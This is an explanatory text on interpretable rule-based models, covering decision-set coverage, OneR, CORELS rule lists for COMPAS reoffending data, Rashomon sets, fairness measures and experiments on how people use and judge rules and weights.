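Explanations should also be general, but a set of short, correct rules that never conflict can still cover few cases. In June 2026, *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* reported that on twelve datasets the rules from the method of Lakkaraju and colleagues covered only 35% of new cases on average, and those from RIPPER 31%. The default rule decided the rest, yet average accuracy was still 82% and 80%, respectively.

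The income dataset is the extreme case. The interpretable decision set was right about 81% of people, but its rules covered only 6%. For the other 94%, the only explanation for the prediction is that no rule applied. Even if the rules were right about everyone they covered, the default rule accounted for at least 75 of the 81 percentage points of accuracy.

If all the rules predict a high income, a person who matches none of them can learn why they weren't predicted to have one by finding a failed condition in each rule. RIPPER works this way by design, since it leaves the most common class to the default rule. But this explanation involves every rule in the set, and accuracy figures don't show how many people will need it.

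The low coverage of interpretable decision sets in the 2026 comparison may be due more to the weights than to the method. Lakkaraju and colleagues required their sets to cover at least 85% of cases, and their medical set covered 87%. The 2026 comparison used weights between 1 and 500 and mentions no coverage requirement. Yang and van Leeuwen, using another implementation, instead got rules so broad that they hardly separated the classes. On a dataset of 19,020 telescope signals used in both comparisons, they measured an AUC of 0.51, about as good as guessing, while the 2026 paper reports 80% accuracy with 21% coverage.

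Rules that are too broad apply to many cases, and Yang and van Leeuwen found that their probabilities held up well on new data. But a rule that covers nearly everyone and gives nearly the average probability explains little about any individual.

The 2026 paper shows that higher coverage doesn't require a bigger model. Its GraphRules algorithm first discards all rules that are too long or not accurate enough. It then picks the rule that covers the most cases, removes any rule whose cases mostly fall under the chosen one, and repeats these two steps until it has enough rules. The resulting sets covered 97% of cases on average and were right on about 85%, with about seven rules of at most four conditions. However, the limit on overlap was loose. Depending on the setting, a rule could remain a candidate even if 40% to 80% of its cases were already covered. The paper lets the user choose the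 tie-break and doesn't report how often the rules disagreed, so some of the people who no longer depend on the default rule may depend on the tie-break instead.

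## Reoffending: how few rules are enough

Many prediction problems need even fewer rules than the seven or so that GraphRules used. In one well-known example, three rules predict who will face new criminal charges about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial risk score based on more than 130 questions. A list this short is easy to read, but other short lists that give different reasons can be almost as accurate.

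### Rules from a single feature

OneR is one of the simplest ways to learn rules. For each feature, it makes one rule per value, which predicts the most common class among the cases with that value. It then keeps the feature whose rules make the fewest errors. For the ten houses in *Decision Rules*, the candidates are:

| Feature | Rules | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| size | small → low, medium → ok, big → high | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 |
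| location | bad → low, good → high | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| pets | no → high, only cats → ok, yes → low | 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 |

OneR therefore picks size. Its rules are right about seven of the ten houses, the same number as the earlier decision list that used both size and location. Because every house has exactly one size, the rules can't conflict and don't need an order or a default rule.

Holte (1993), in *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, compared OneR with C4, a program that learns decision trees, on 16 datasets. On average, OneR's one-feature rules were 5.7 percentage points less accurate than C4's trees on new cases. Without the two datasets on which the rules did worst, the gap was 3.1 points. A rule based on a single vote correctly identified the party of a member of Congress 95.2% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the tree. With the most informative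 vote removed from the data, the figures were 86.8% and 89.4%.

A gap of a few points in accuracy can matter more than it looks. On one set of thyroid data, OneR reached 97.2% and the tree 99.1%, so OneR made about three times as many errors. On breast cancer data, OneR's 68.7% was slightly below the 70.3% from always predicting the more common outcome. The tree reached only 72.0%, so the gap was small mainly because neither method had learned much. On chess endgames, OneR did far worse than the tree, with 67.6% against 99.2%. Nearly all of the 36 features had just two values, and none could determine alone whether a position was won.

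One-feature rules can also be easy to apply but hard to make sense of. Molnar used OneR to predict the sex of penguins, and it chose the depth of the bill:

| Bill depth | Prediction |
|---|---|
| 13.1 to 14.7 mm | female |
| 14.7 to 16.3 mm | male |
| 16.3 to 18 mm | female |
| above 18 mm | male |

These rules were right about 80 of 110 penguins, but they don't explain why the prediction switches back and forth, because they leave out species. Within each species, males have deeper bills than females. Gentoos have shallower bills than the other two species, so the first two rows mostly describe Gentoos and the last two mostly describe the others.

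### Three rules and 130 questions

COMPAS scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Its formula is a trade secret of Northpointe, a company now called Equivant. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica argued that the scores were biased against black defendants. ProPublica's data covered people in Broward County, Florida, who received a score before trial in 2013 or 2014.

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used these data to find out whether a transparent model could predict as well as COMPAS. Their program, CORELS, learned this list:

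```
IF age = 18-20 AND sex = male        THEN yes
ELSE IF age = 21-22 AND priors = 2-3 THEN yes
ELSE IF priors > 3                   THEN yes
ELSE no
```

"Yes" means the person will face a charge for a new crime within two years, and "priors" is the number of earlier offences. Of the 6,907 people with complete records, 46% faced a new charge.

In each of ten rounds, CORELS learned from nine tenths of these people and made predictions for the rest. Its lists were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time, counting a score of 5 or more as a "yes". This difference is much smaller than the variation between rounds. More complex methods such as random forests did not do significantly better either. Predicting "no" for everyone would be right about 54% of the time, so all these models are only moderately useful.

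The comparison favours CORELS a little, since CORELS was trained on data from people in the same county, while COMPAS produced its scores before anyone knew the outcomes. It also counts scores of 5 and 10 as the same, although a judge would see the difference.

All three rules predict "yes", so, as with RIPPER's penguin rules, a reader can understand each one by itself. The rules predict "yes" for a 19-year-old man with no priors but "no" for his twin sister. The predictions differ because he is male, which many people would not accept as a reason to treat him differently.

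The model can do without this reason. When Angelino and colleagues allowed only age and priors, CORELS found the same list in all ten rounds:

```
IF priors > 3                      THEN yes
ELSE IF age < 25 AND priors = 2-3  THEN yes
ELSE no
```

Its accuracy was again comparable to that of COMPAS, but both twins now get a "no".

### The price of a rule

CORELS gives every list a score, and the list with the lowest score wins:

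`score = share of errors + λ × number of rules`

Here λ is the penalty for each rule, whereas in Bayesian Rule Lists it was the expected number of rules. The default rule carries no penalty, and a rule with two conditions carries the same penalty as a rule with one.

With a λ of 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the number of errors by more than 1% of the 6,217 training cases, which means at least 63 fewer errors. Angelino and colleagues used a λ of 0.005 for the Florida lists, so 32 fewer errors were enough.

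Suppose a list of three rules is wrong about 34% of people, and a fourth rule would reduce this to 33.2%, which is about 50 fewer errors:

| λ | Score with three rules | Score with four rules | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.340 + 0.030 = 0.370 | 0.332 + 0.040 = 0.372 | three rules |
| 0.005 | 0.340 + 0.015 = 0.355 | 0.332 + 0.020 = 0.352 | four rules |

The number of rules in the list therefore depends partly on λ, the penalty the user chose for each rule. Angelino and colleagues also used CORELS to predict whether people stopped and searched by the New York police were carrying a weapon. The best list had two rules when λ was 0.04, three when it was 0.01, and between six and ten when it was 0.0025.

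The penalty λ for each rule also sets a minimum for how general a rule has to be. Removing a rule avoids the penalty and, at worst, turns all of that rule's correct predictions into errors. So every rule in the best list must correctly predict the outcome for at least a fraction λ of the training cases, or 32 people for the Florida list. The list would therefore leave out a rare circumstance that determined the outcome for only 20 people.

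### How CORELS proves that a list is the best

CORELS had about 122 possible IF-parts to choose from, each with one or two conditions. These can form about 25 billion lists of up to five rules. CORELS uses a method called branch and bound to avoid checking most of them. It builds lists from the top and discards beginnings that can't lead to the best list.

This works because a later rule can't correct an earlier one. If the first two rules are wrong about some people, every list that begins with those rules is wrong about them too. The errors so far plus the penalty for the rules so far are therefore a lower bound on the score of every such list.

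Suppose CORELS has found a list with a score of 0.350 and is now evaluating two rules that together misclassify 34.2% of all people. With λ = 0.005, the bound is 0.342 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.352. No list that starts with these two rules can score below 0.350, so CORELS discards all such lists at once, including almost 1.7 million with exactly three more rules.

Two other facts shorten the search considerably. The same IF-parts cover the same people in any order, so CORELS only has to extend the best order. Some errors are also unavoidable, because a list makes the same prediction for people with identical features, even if their outcomes differ. If 40 out of 100 such people face a new charge, every list will be wrong about at least 40 of the 100. On the Florida data, the search took about a minute on average when the bound included these errors, but ran out of memory after more than two hours when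 it didn't.

In one typical run, CORELS checked 28 million beginnings of rule lists in about 36 seconds. Checking every list of up to ten rules would have taken about 21 million years. The program usually found the best list within a second or two and spent the rest of the time proving that no other list was better.

Bayesian Rule Lists offers no such proof, but the proof of optimality covers only lists made from these IF-parts and scored on the training data with this λ. A list that does slightly worse on these people might do better on new ones. The conditions in the best list also need not be causes, just as asthma did not protect patients from pneumonia.

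### Other lists that would do almost as well

The best list changed little from one round to the next. In seven of the ten rounds, CORELS found the three rules above, though not always in the same order. In the other three, it added "IF age = 23-25 AND priors = 2-3 THEN yes". A 24-year-old with two priors would get a "no" from seven lists and a "yes" from three. But this is a mild test of stability, since any two training sets shared eight ninths of their people. When Angelino and colleagues lowered the penalty for each rule, the lists became longer and varied more.

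Even if the best list stays the same, there may be others that are nearly as good. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. The Rashomon set contains every model that is almost as accurate as the best one, meaning that

`error of the model ≤ error of the best model + ε`

where ε is the tolerance. Mata, Kanamori and Arimura (2022), in *Computing the Collection of Good Models for Rule Lists*, computed this set for the COMPAS data, using lists with at most two rules and a default. With a tolerance of 15 percentage points, it contained 23,354 lists. That tolerance is very generous, and probably lets in lists that are no better than predicting "no" for everyone.

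The results are more worrying when the tolerance is one point. For 29% of people, at least one list in the set made a different prediction from the best list. A single list could differ from the best one for about 11% of people, or 110 out of 1,000. If that list is one point less accurate, about 60 of these predictions change from right to wrong and about 50 from wrong to right. Accuracy therefore changes little, even though 110 people get a different prediction.

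Mata and colleagues print two lists that are further apart:

```
List A (62.5% accurate)
IF juvenile felonies > 0 AND current charge = felony THEN yes
ELSE IF juvenile misdemeanours = 0 AND priors > 3    THEN yes
ELSE no

List B (60.9% accurate)
IF sex = male AND juvenile crimes > 0                THEN yes
ELSE IF age = 18-20 AND priors = 0                   THEN yes
ELSE no
```

The two lists give different predictions for 32.5% of people. List A predicts "yes" for a 40-year-old man with five priors and no juvenile record, while list B predicts "no". The predictions are reversed for a 19-year-old man with no record. The three-rule CORELS list predicts "yes" for both.

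Suppose a court uses list B and tells the 19-year-old that the prediction is based on his age and lack of priors. That is true, but he could reply that list A is slightly more accurate and would have predicted "no" for him. The rule explains the prediction, but the court should also explain why it chose list B.

The choice also affects whole groups. Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024), in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models*, examined decision sets for the COMPAS data with accuracies between 56% and 65%. The gap between racial groups in the share of people predicted to reoffend varied widely, even between two sets of similar accuracy.

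This variety can also be useful. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026), in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, favour computing the whole set and letting users choose from it. Users may want a model that is fair, relies on certain features or fits what they know about causes, and these preferences are often hard to specify before training. The paper's program, PRAXIS, finds nearly all the good decision trees for a dataset much faster than earlier methods. With small changes, it is also guaranteed to find every good rule list of a simple kind.

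Good models are hard to find by chance. Heile and colleagues cite an estimate that even a large Rashomon set of trees contains only about 10⁻³⁷ percent of all possible trees. A common shortcut is to resample the data many times and train one model on each sample, but this misses many good models because each run returns only its best model. So the ten similar lists from CORELS are not evidence that the Florida data support only one explanation.

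### Rules that decide and rules that imitate

If a court made its predictions with the CORELS list, the list would be a true explanation of them, because nothing else would go into them. But it wouldn't explain anyone's COMPAS score, because CORELS learned from the new charges and never used the scores. Similar accuracy doesn't mean similar predictions. One model was wrong for 33.5% of people and the other for 34%, so if they never made the same mistake, they would disagree on 67.5% of people. The real figure is surely much lower, but we can't work it out from the accuracies alone.

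To explain COMPAS with rules, one would need a surrogate, which here means a rule list trained to predict its scores. If the list agrees with COMPAS for 90% of people, then for the other 10% its rules explain a prediction that COMPAS didn't make.

A surrogate can give the wrong reason even when its prediction matches the original model's. For instance, a sample COMPAS questionnaire asks how often the person has moved in the last 12 months. If young people move more often, a surrogate that uses only age and priors might attribute a 20-year-old man's high score to his age when the actual cause was his three moves.

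Aïvodji, Ferry and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Rule Lists*, warn that surrogate explanations can also be manipulated to make an unfair model look fairer than it is. The Rashomon effect suggests an easy way to do this. When many surrogates imitate a model about equally well, its owner could publish one that omits an embarrassing factor, and readers who can't see the original model couldn't tell. If a rule list makes the decisions itself, there is no hidden model to misdescribe, although the owner can still choose a convenient list from the Rashomon set.

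### The dispute about fairness

ProPublica's central finding was that COMPAS's errors differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly flagged a larger share of black defendants than of white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it had missed a larger share of white defendants.

Angelino and colleagues found almost the same pattern in the predictions of CORELS, which used only age, sex and criminal history. Even when they let it use race, none of the best lists included it. They suggest that the pattern comes from the data, because the black defendants tended to be younger and had more past crimes on record, an average of 4.4 compared with 2.6. They think this could help explain why ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased.

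Their result shows that a model can produce this pattern without using race, but COMPAS, whose formula is secret, could have the same error rates for other reasons. The pattern could also still be unfair, because the outcome in these data is a new charge, which depends on the police and prosecutors as well as on the defendant. If police and prosecutors are quicker to charge black people for the same behaviour, that affects both the criminal records in the rules and the outcomes used to test them.

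People also disagree about what fairness requires. Aïvodji and colleagues define six measures, and two of them are enough to show the problem. Predictive equality means that the model wrongly flags the same share of non-reoffenders in each group. Predictive parity means that the same share of flagged people reoffend in each group. In this invented example, the model meets one standard but not the other:

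| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffended | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged by the model | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged and reoffended | 300 | 180 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffended | 60% | 60% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 200 of 500 (40%) | 120 of 700 (17%) |

The model's defenders can say that a flag means the same thing in both groups, while critics can point out that people in group A who would not have reoffended are more than twice as likely to be flagged as similar people in the other group. Both are right, and people can't decide which standard should count by reading the model's rules. Once they have chosen one, a program can enforce it. FairCORELS, by Aïvodji and colleagues, extends CORELS to accept a rule list only if its unfairness, by the chosen measure, stays below a limit.

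The stronger objections to COMPAS are about its questions. One is "Was one of your parents ever sent to jail or prison?", which the defendant has no control over. Angelino and colleagues add that a form with over 130 questions is prone to mistakes, and that courts have miscalculated even a public score with nine factors. The CORELS list uses only three facts, which a defendant can check without a calculator.

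But they don't recommend using their particular lists in court, and write that the models are only predictive and unsuitable for making policy. One reason is that CORELS counts all errors equally, so flagging someone who would not have reoffended adds as much to the score as missing someone who would.

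## Experiments on rule length: what people can use and what convinces them

CORELS penalizes every extra rule, and other learners penalize every extra condition, partly in the belief that people find smaller models easier to understand. Some experiments have tested this belief by timing people while they applied rules. Others asked people which of two rules seemed more plausible. Larger rule sets slowed people down, but people did not find shorter rules more convincing, and on two of four topics they leaned towards the longer ones.

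### Feeding aliens by the rules

Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, studied which kinds of complexity slow readers of a decision set the most. They wrote the sets by hand, for a setting in which nobody could have prior knowledge. A computer had supposedly worked out what each of several aliens likes to eat in various circumstances. Participants saw the circumstances, the rules for one alien and a recommended meal, and had to say whether the meal agreed with the rules. In a second version with the same logic, the rules matched symptoms with drugs.

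The sets had between two and ten lines, and the THEN-parts had between two and five terms. The researchers also varied how often a condition reappeared and how many new concepts the rules defined. In this example, based on one of theirs, the first line defines "windy" for one particular alien:

```
IF coughing OR checking the news THEN windy
IF weekend AND windy             THEN fruit AND grains
```

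A single longer rule can do the same job without the new word:

```
IF weekend AND (coughing OR checking the news) THEN fruit AND grains
```

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiments with two more tasks. In one, participants had to recommend a meal themselves. In the other, they had to say whether changing one circumstance would affect whether the recommended meal suited the alien. The table shows how many more seconds people who answered correctly took with each addition. The 2018 figures are for checking a recommendation, and the 2019 figures cover all three tasks.

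| One more | Recipes, 2018 | Medicine, 2018 | Recipes, 2019 | Medicine, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| new concept | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| term in the THEN-part | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| repetition of a condition | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

A new concept slowed people more than any other single addition. In the 2019 experiments, going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added eight or nine. In 2018, eight extra lines had added between 26 and 30 seconds, so the delay per line depends heavily on the details of the task. In the 2019 regression table, the effect of extra lines was statistically significant only for medicine after correction for multiple tests, but the paper's text gives recipes as the significant case. Repetition had no significant effect in 2019.

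Accuracy changed much less, probably because the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed. In the 2018 medicine version, extra lines lowered accuracy slightly and extra concepts raised it slightly. Narayanan and colleagues wonder whether some kinds of complexity make people think more carefully. In pilot studies with time limits, accuracy fell sharply because people tended to guess as time ran out. A doctor in a hurry might therefore make mistakes on rules that only slowed these participants down.

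People mostly rated rules as easier to use when they responded faster with them. The pay may partly explain this, because someone who earns a fixed amount per task earns more per hour with rules that are quick to use.

### Why names didn't help

Participants were 8 to 15 seconds faster when the rules spelled a concept out than when they gave it a name. The researchers had expected names to save time. *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), a shorter paper on the same experiments, gives the psychological reason. People can hold only about seven items in mind, but an item can be a whole chunk of information. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA.

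To use a named concept, a reader has to find out whether the alien counts as "windy" and then find the rule about windy aliens. The names were useful for only one question, because every question concerned a different alien. MYCIN's rules also used intermediate concepts, such as "immunosuppressed", but a doctor already knows that word and will need it again. The experiments therefore show that learning unfamiliar vocabulary slows people down, but leave open whether familiar vocabulary saves time.

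Intermediate concepts can make the model much shorter for some relations. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of checking whether an odd or even number of five features are true, which takes 16 rules with five conditions each. With three intermediate concepts, each giving the answer for some of the features, it takes eight rules with two conditions each. They expect people to find the shorter version easier, but there is little evidence for this. In a small study they describe, people answered questions about a family tree using differently structured definitions of relations such as "great-grandfather". The results partly supported the idea that structure helps when it makes the definitions shorter, but meaningful names didn't consistently make people faster.

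### What the alien experiments leave untested

Neither alien study varied only the number of conditions. The researchers lengthened the THEN-parts instead, because participants could quickly scan an IF-part for the relevant circumstance but had to read the whole THEN-part. Molnar's limit of three conditions is therefore still based on experience. The comparison of named and spelled-out concepts comes closest to testing it. In that comparison, participants used a longer IF-part more quickly than an additional rule.

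Lage and colleagues also conclude that designers of decision sets may have worried too much about overlap, since repeated conditions slowed people down so little. But repeating a condition is different from overlap, which occurs when two rules apply to the same case. "IF weekend AND sunny" and "IF weekend AND rainy" repeat a condition, but they can't both apply on a day that is either sunny or rainy. "IF size = big" and "IF location = bad" share no condition, yet both apply to a big house in a bad location. Overlap causes problems when the rules contradict each other, and these experiments didn't measure the effect of such contradictions.

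Their results on the third task are more worrying for rules as explanations. Participants took 9 to 21 seconds longer to decide whether a change in circumstances would make a difference than to make a recommendation, and they were significantly less accurate in five of the six experiments. This task is the closest to a contrastive question. Lage and colleagues point out that someone who wants to know whether a model would have treated a person of another race or gender in the same way has to solve a task like this. Participants probably had to work through the rules once for the original case and again for the changed one, though software could do the second round for them.

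### The same rules in columns

Counting lines and conditions also misses how the rules look on the page. Yuan, Nov and Bertini (2021), in *Visualizing Rule Sets*, kept the rules the same and changed only the layout. They used 18 rules with up to three conditions each, learned from data on diabetes. In a pilot study, people had guessed the answers from what they knew about diabetes, so the researchers renamed the features after minerals and invented a disease. Three made-up rules in this style are:

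```
IF calcium = high AND zinc = low      THEN risk = high
IF magnesium = low AND calcium = high THEN risk = high
IF zinc = high                        THEN risk = low
```

In an aligned layout, every feature has its own column:

| Calcium | Zinc | Magnesium | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | low | | high |
| high | | low | high |
| | high | | low |

Each of the 303 participants in the analysis saw one layout. One type of question asked for the most common prediction among the rules that match, for example, a person with high calcium. With ordinary text, people took over 40 seconds on average because they had to search every rule for the relevant word. With aligned columns, they were about 19 seconds faster. The other type of question started from the prediction and asked, for example, for the most common value of magnesium among the rules that predict a high risk. For these questions, alignment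 saved between 7 and 11 seconds, up to 4 of which were due to small graphics replacing words.

Accuracy was high with every layout and differed by three percentage points at most. People were slightly more confident with aligned columns when they had to find a prediction, although Yuan and colleagues had expected them to trust the familiar text more. The disadvantage of aligned columns is that they can take up too much space. A table with eight features fits on a screen, but a set of short rules about hundreds of features would produce a table of mostly empty cells.

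Huysmans and colleagues (2011) also compared decision tables, decision trees and lists of rules for credit decisions, and people did best with the tables. According to Fürnkranz and colleagues, the study also found that larger models led to slower, less accurate and less confident answers, though the relation was weaker in some parts of the study. Yuan and colleagues review other comparisons with different results. In one, people made better investment decisions with trees than with tables. In another, people did better with structured text than with either when they had to find the conditions that lead to a given action. The best layout seems to depend on the question, so a tool that can switch between layouts may be more useful than one with a fixed layout.

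### Which rule would you believe?

None of these participants had to say whether they believed a rule. To study that, Fürnkranz and colleagues used algorithms to produce 158 pairs of rules on traffic accidents, the quality of living in cities, film ratings and mushrooms. The rules in a pair covered about the same number of cases and mostly had similar accuracy, but usually differed in length. One pair, slightly simplified, was:

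```
IF gills = broad AND stalk above ring = smooth
   AND rings = one AND spore print = brown     THEN edible
IF smell = anise                               THEN edible
```

Online workers from the United States, Britain and Canada said which rule was more plausible and whether their preference was weak or strong. The researchers chose topics that people could follow without being able to tell which rule was right, and told the workers they didn't have to check the facts.

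| Topic | Pairs | Judgements | Correlation with length (τ) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents | 80 | 408 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Quality of living | 36 | 184 | 0.20 | 0.002 |
| Films | 32 | 160 | −0.01 | 0.84 |
| Mushrooms | 10 | 250 | 0.37 | below 0.001 |

Kendall's τ ranges from −1 to 1, and a positive value means people tended to prefer the longer rule. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as strong as the one observed if length had no effect. People did not clearly prefer short rules on any topic, and they had a weak to moderate preference for longer rules about cities and mushrooms.

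The mushroom result is less certain than its p-value suggests. It comes from only ten pairs of rules, which 84 people judged 250 times in total, and the test treated every judgement as independent. The correlation would look the same if the longer rule in a few pairs happened to mention something that sounded relevant. The whole study collected 2,958 judgements from 390 people, but only the 1,002 in the table tested length directly. The others came from follow-up experiments on possible causes.

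A longer rule can appeal to readers because it tells them more about the thing it predicts. "IF trunk THEN elephant" is enough to recognise an elephant, but a rule that also lists tusks, big ears and grey skin gives a better picture to someone who has never seen one. Kliegr, Bahník and Fürnkranz (2018), in *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on interpretation*, add that people often confuse a statement with its inverse, here "IF elephant THEN trunk". If they read a rule as a description of the whole class, a rule with one condition will seem incomplete.

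### Biases that favour one rule over another

Kliegr and colleagues discuss twenty psychological effects that could influence how people judge rules. They predict most of these influences from experiments on other topics, but Fürnkranz and colleagues tested a few on their pairs of rules.

**The conjunction fallacy.** In a famous experiment, people read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. Of the participants, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller:

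`P(bank teller AND feminist) ≤ P(bank teller)`

The usual explanation is that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist. The longer mushroom rule may persuade people in the same way, because its four conditions sound like a description of an edible mushroom. But an extra condition can make a rule more accurate, as "size = big" did for the houses in good locations, so preferring the longer rule isn't necessarily a fallacy. It would be a mistake to think that the extra condition makes the rule apply to more cases.

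Some people do seem to think this, because "and" is ambiguous. "She invited friends and colleagues" normally means both groups, not only the colleagues who are also friends. One of the film rules was:

`IF released in 2010 AND language = English THEN rating = bad`

The rule covers only the 55 films in the data that are both from 2010 and in English. Someone reading it in the everyday way would think it covers all the films from 2010 plus all 995 English-language films.

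Fürnkranz and colleagues therefore gave a second group the same pairs, with added test questions that people could answer only if they understood "and" in the logical sense. The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities (τ fell from 0.20 to −0.03) but only weakened for mushrooms (from 0.37 to 0.28). Misreading "and" may explain part of the preference, but the added questions also changed who took part. The share of people who failed the initial quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so those who passed may also have been more careful in other ways.

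**Insensitivity to sample size.** People pay too little attention to how many cases a percentage is based on. Kliegr and colleagues illustrate this with two rules about films:

```
IF year = 2006 AND language = English      THEN good (accuracy 80%, support 10%)
IF year = 2006 AND director = John Smith   THEN good (accuracy 90%, support 1%)
```

With 1,000 films, the first rule is correct for 80 of the 100 films it covers, and the second for 9 of 10. The 95% confidence intervals for their accuracy are about 71% to 87% for the first rule and 60% to 98% for the second, so the second may well be worse. A reader who looks only at accuracy will therefore tend to choose longer rules.

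When Fürnkranz and colleagues showed people the accuracy and support of the film rules, preferences shifted towards the more accurate rule (τ = 0.24, versus 0.00 with the numbers hidden). Support had no detectable influence (τ = −0.08). Kliegr and colleagues recommend giving counts, such as "80 out of 100", because people reason better with them than with percentages, but participants in the film experiment saw both and still showed no sign of using support. An interval like the ones above might work better, because it shows how uncertain the accuracy is when a rule is based on few cases.

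**The weak evidence effect.** Not every bias favours longer rules. Weak evidence for a conclusion can make people believe it less, as when slightly incriminating forensic evidence lowered participants' belief that a suspect was guilty. Compare:

```
IF smell = foul                    THEN poisonous
IF smell = foul AND veil = white   THEN poisonous
```

According to the weak evidence effect, adding a white veil as a second condition to a rule that already lists a foul smell should make the rule less convincing, because only the smell sounds like a good reason to avoid a mushroom.

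The existing data give this prediction little support. Fürnkranz and colleagues collected separate ratings of how relevant each condition or feature was. On most topics, people preferred the rule with the single most relevant one, and this mattered more than average relevance. For mushrooms, higher average relevance went with slightly lower plausibility. One highly relevant condition seems to be enough to make up for several weak ones. But the ratings for mushroom features came from only 31 people, after the researchers excluded two thirds of participants for giving very short justifications, and nobody compared the same rule with and without a weak condition.

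**Recognition.** When people can't judge two things directly, they tend to favour the one they have heard of. Asked which city is larger, many Westerners choose Hong Kong over Chongqing, which has about four times as many inhabitants. With rules, this could work as follows:

```
IF city has hosted the Summer Olympics   THEN quality of living = high
IF city was an Imperial Free City        THEN quality of living = high
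```

Many readers have never heard of Imperial Free Cities, the self-governing towns of the Holy Roman Empire, and may trust the Olympic rule more for that reason alone. A longer rule is more likely to include a familiar condition, but also an unfamiliar one. Fürnkranz and colleagues used the links to each condition's Wikipedia page to estimate how well known it was, and found no significant relation with plausibility on any of the three topics they tested. Links are a crude substitute for asking people what they recognise, so the effect of familiarity on plausibility remains largely untested.

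In an earlier study by one of the same researchers, people also tended to trust rules whose conditions belonged together. They would accept that a city is pleasant if it has been a European Capital of Culture and has many book publishers, but were more doubtful if the second condition was about the number of airlines founded there. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that a rule learner can favour related conditions without losing much accuracy if the data have many features to choose from. The resulting rules are no shorter, so counting conditions wouldn't show the improvement.

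### A convincing rule can be hard to use

The results of the timing experiments and the plausibility experiments are compatible. To use the short mushroom rule, a person only has to smell the mushroom once, while the long rule requires examining the gills, stalk, rings and spores. Someone who only judges the two rules on a screen can enjoy the extra detail without doing any of these checks.

People may even accept a rule that they can't apply correctly. Fürnkranz and colleagues treat comprehension as a precondition for plausibility, yet 44% of the people who took the stricter quiz for the mushroom rules failed it. Many participants in the first experiment, which didn't check comprehension, had probably misread the "and" in the rules they judged. A high plausibility rating can't replace a test of whether people can apply the rule.

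No study described here tested both what people can use and what convinces them with the same people and the same rules. The participants worked online for small payments (seven cents per judgement in the plausibility study), and most had no stake in the answer. In the 2019 alien experiments, only 367 of the 900 recruits met the criteria for inclusion, mainly because the others had failed the practice questions. The remaining participants were presumably better at following rules than the average recruit, so the results may understate how often ordinary users make mistakes. Using aliens allowed a fair comparison of rule forms, but it also meant that participants lacked the kind of knowledge a doctor or a loan officer would use to notice a strange rule.

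Knowledge of the subject can reverse people's preference for shorter or longer models. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a study in which 100 students compared models of different sizes. The students found larger models easier to understand when the subject was labour agreements, which they were expected to know something about, but preferred smaller ones for contact lenses. In a 1993 study, medical experts rejected learned rules as too short and preferred a model that considered every feature of the patient. These studies are small and old, but they suggest that experts may want more conditions than the crowd workers did.

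Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a method that adds detail to a short rule without lengthening the rule itself. It adds "supporting factors", features that aren't in the rule but are much more common in one class than in the other. Medical experts found rules with these factors more plausible. The display should keep the factors separate from the conditions, because they play no part in the prediction. If they looked like conditions, the explanation would be more convincing but would misdescribe the model.

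## Wine and mushrooms: rules compared with weights

A developer can explain a model with weights instead of rules. Weights show how strongly each feature pushes the prediction, and in which direction. *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) compared the two forms and found that rules worked better for mushrooms and weights worked better for wine. With either form, people found it hard to work out how to change a prediction.

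### Two explanations of the same AI

The researchers trained one small neural network to sort wines into high and low quality and another to sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous, each using six features. They labeled the classes "Type 1" and "Type 2" on screen to stop people from relying on what they already knew.

The rules came as a decision tree with two or three levels of cut-offs. The weights came as a table with three or six factors, which the reader combines like this:

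`total = adjustment + factor 1 × value 1 + factor 2 × value 2 + ...`

A positive total means Type 2 and a negative one means Type 1. The adjustment and the factors are the same for every wine.

Both explanations were surrogates, and the researchers chose cases in which each agreed with the network 90% of the time. A person who followed either one perfectly would therefore have predicted the network's answer in 90% of cases, compared with 50% by guessing.

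Participants had two tasks. In the first, they predicted the network's answer. In the second, they saw its answer and had to change one feature as little as possible to make the network give the other answer. The explanation was on the screen in some trials, and in others they had to remember it.

Bin Rawshan and colleagues first interviewed 24 students, who thought aloud while they worked. They then ran the main study online with 340 people, who each did 40 trials of each task. The researchers report 27,600 trials in total. One group learned from rules, one from weights and one from a mixture. The researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a short comprehension test, so the results describe only readers who understood the basics.

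### What people got right

| Task | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predict, mushrooms, explanation visible | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Predict, mushrooms, from memory | 63.9% | no significant change |
| Predict, wine, explanation visible | 74.8% | no significant change |
| Predict, wine, from memory | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Change the answer, wine | 26.8% | 43.6% |

"No significant change" means people shown weights did about as well with the table as without it. People's performance did not differ significantly between the forms of explanation when the task was to change the answer on mushrooms.

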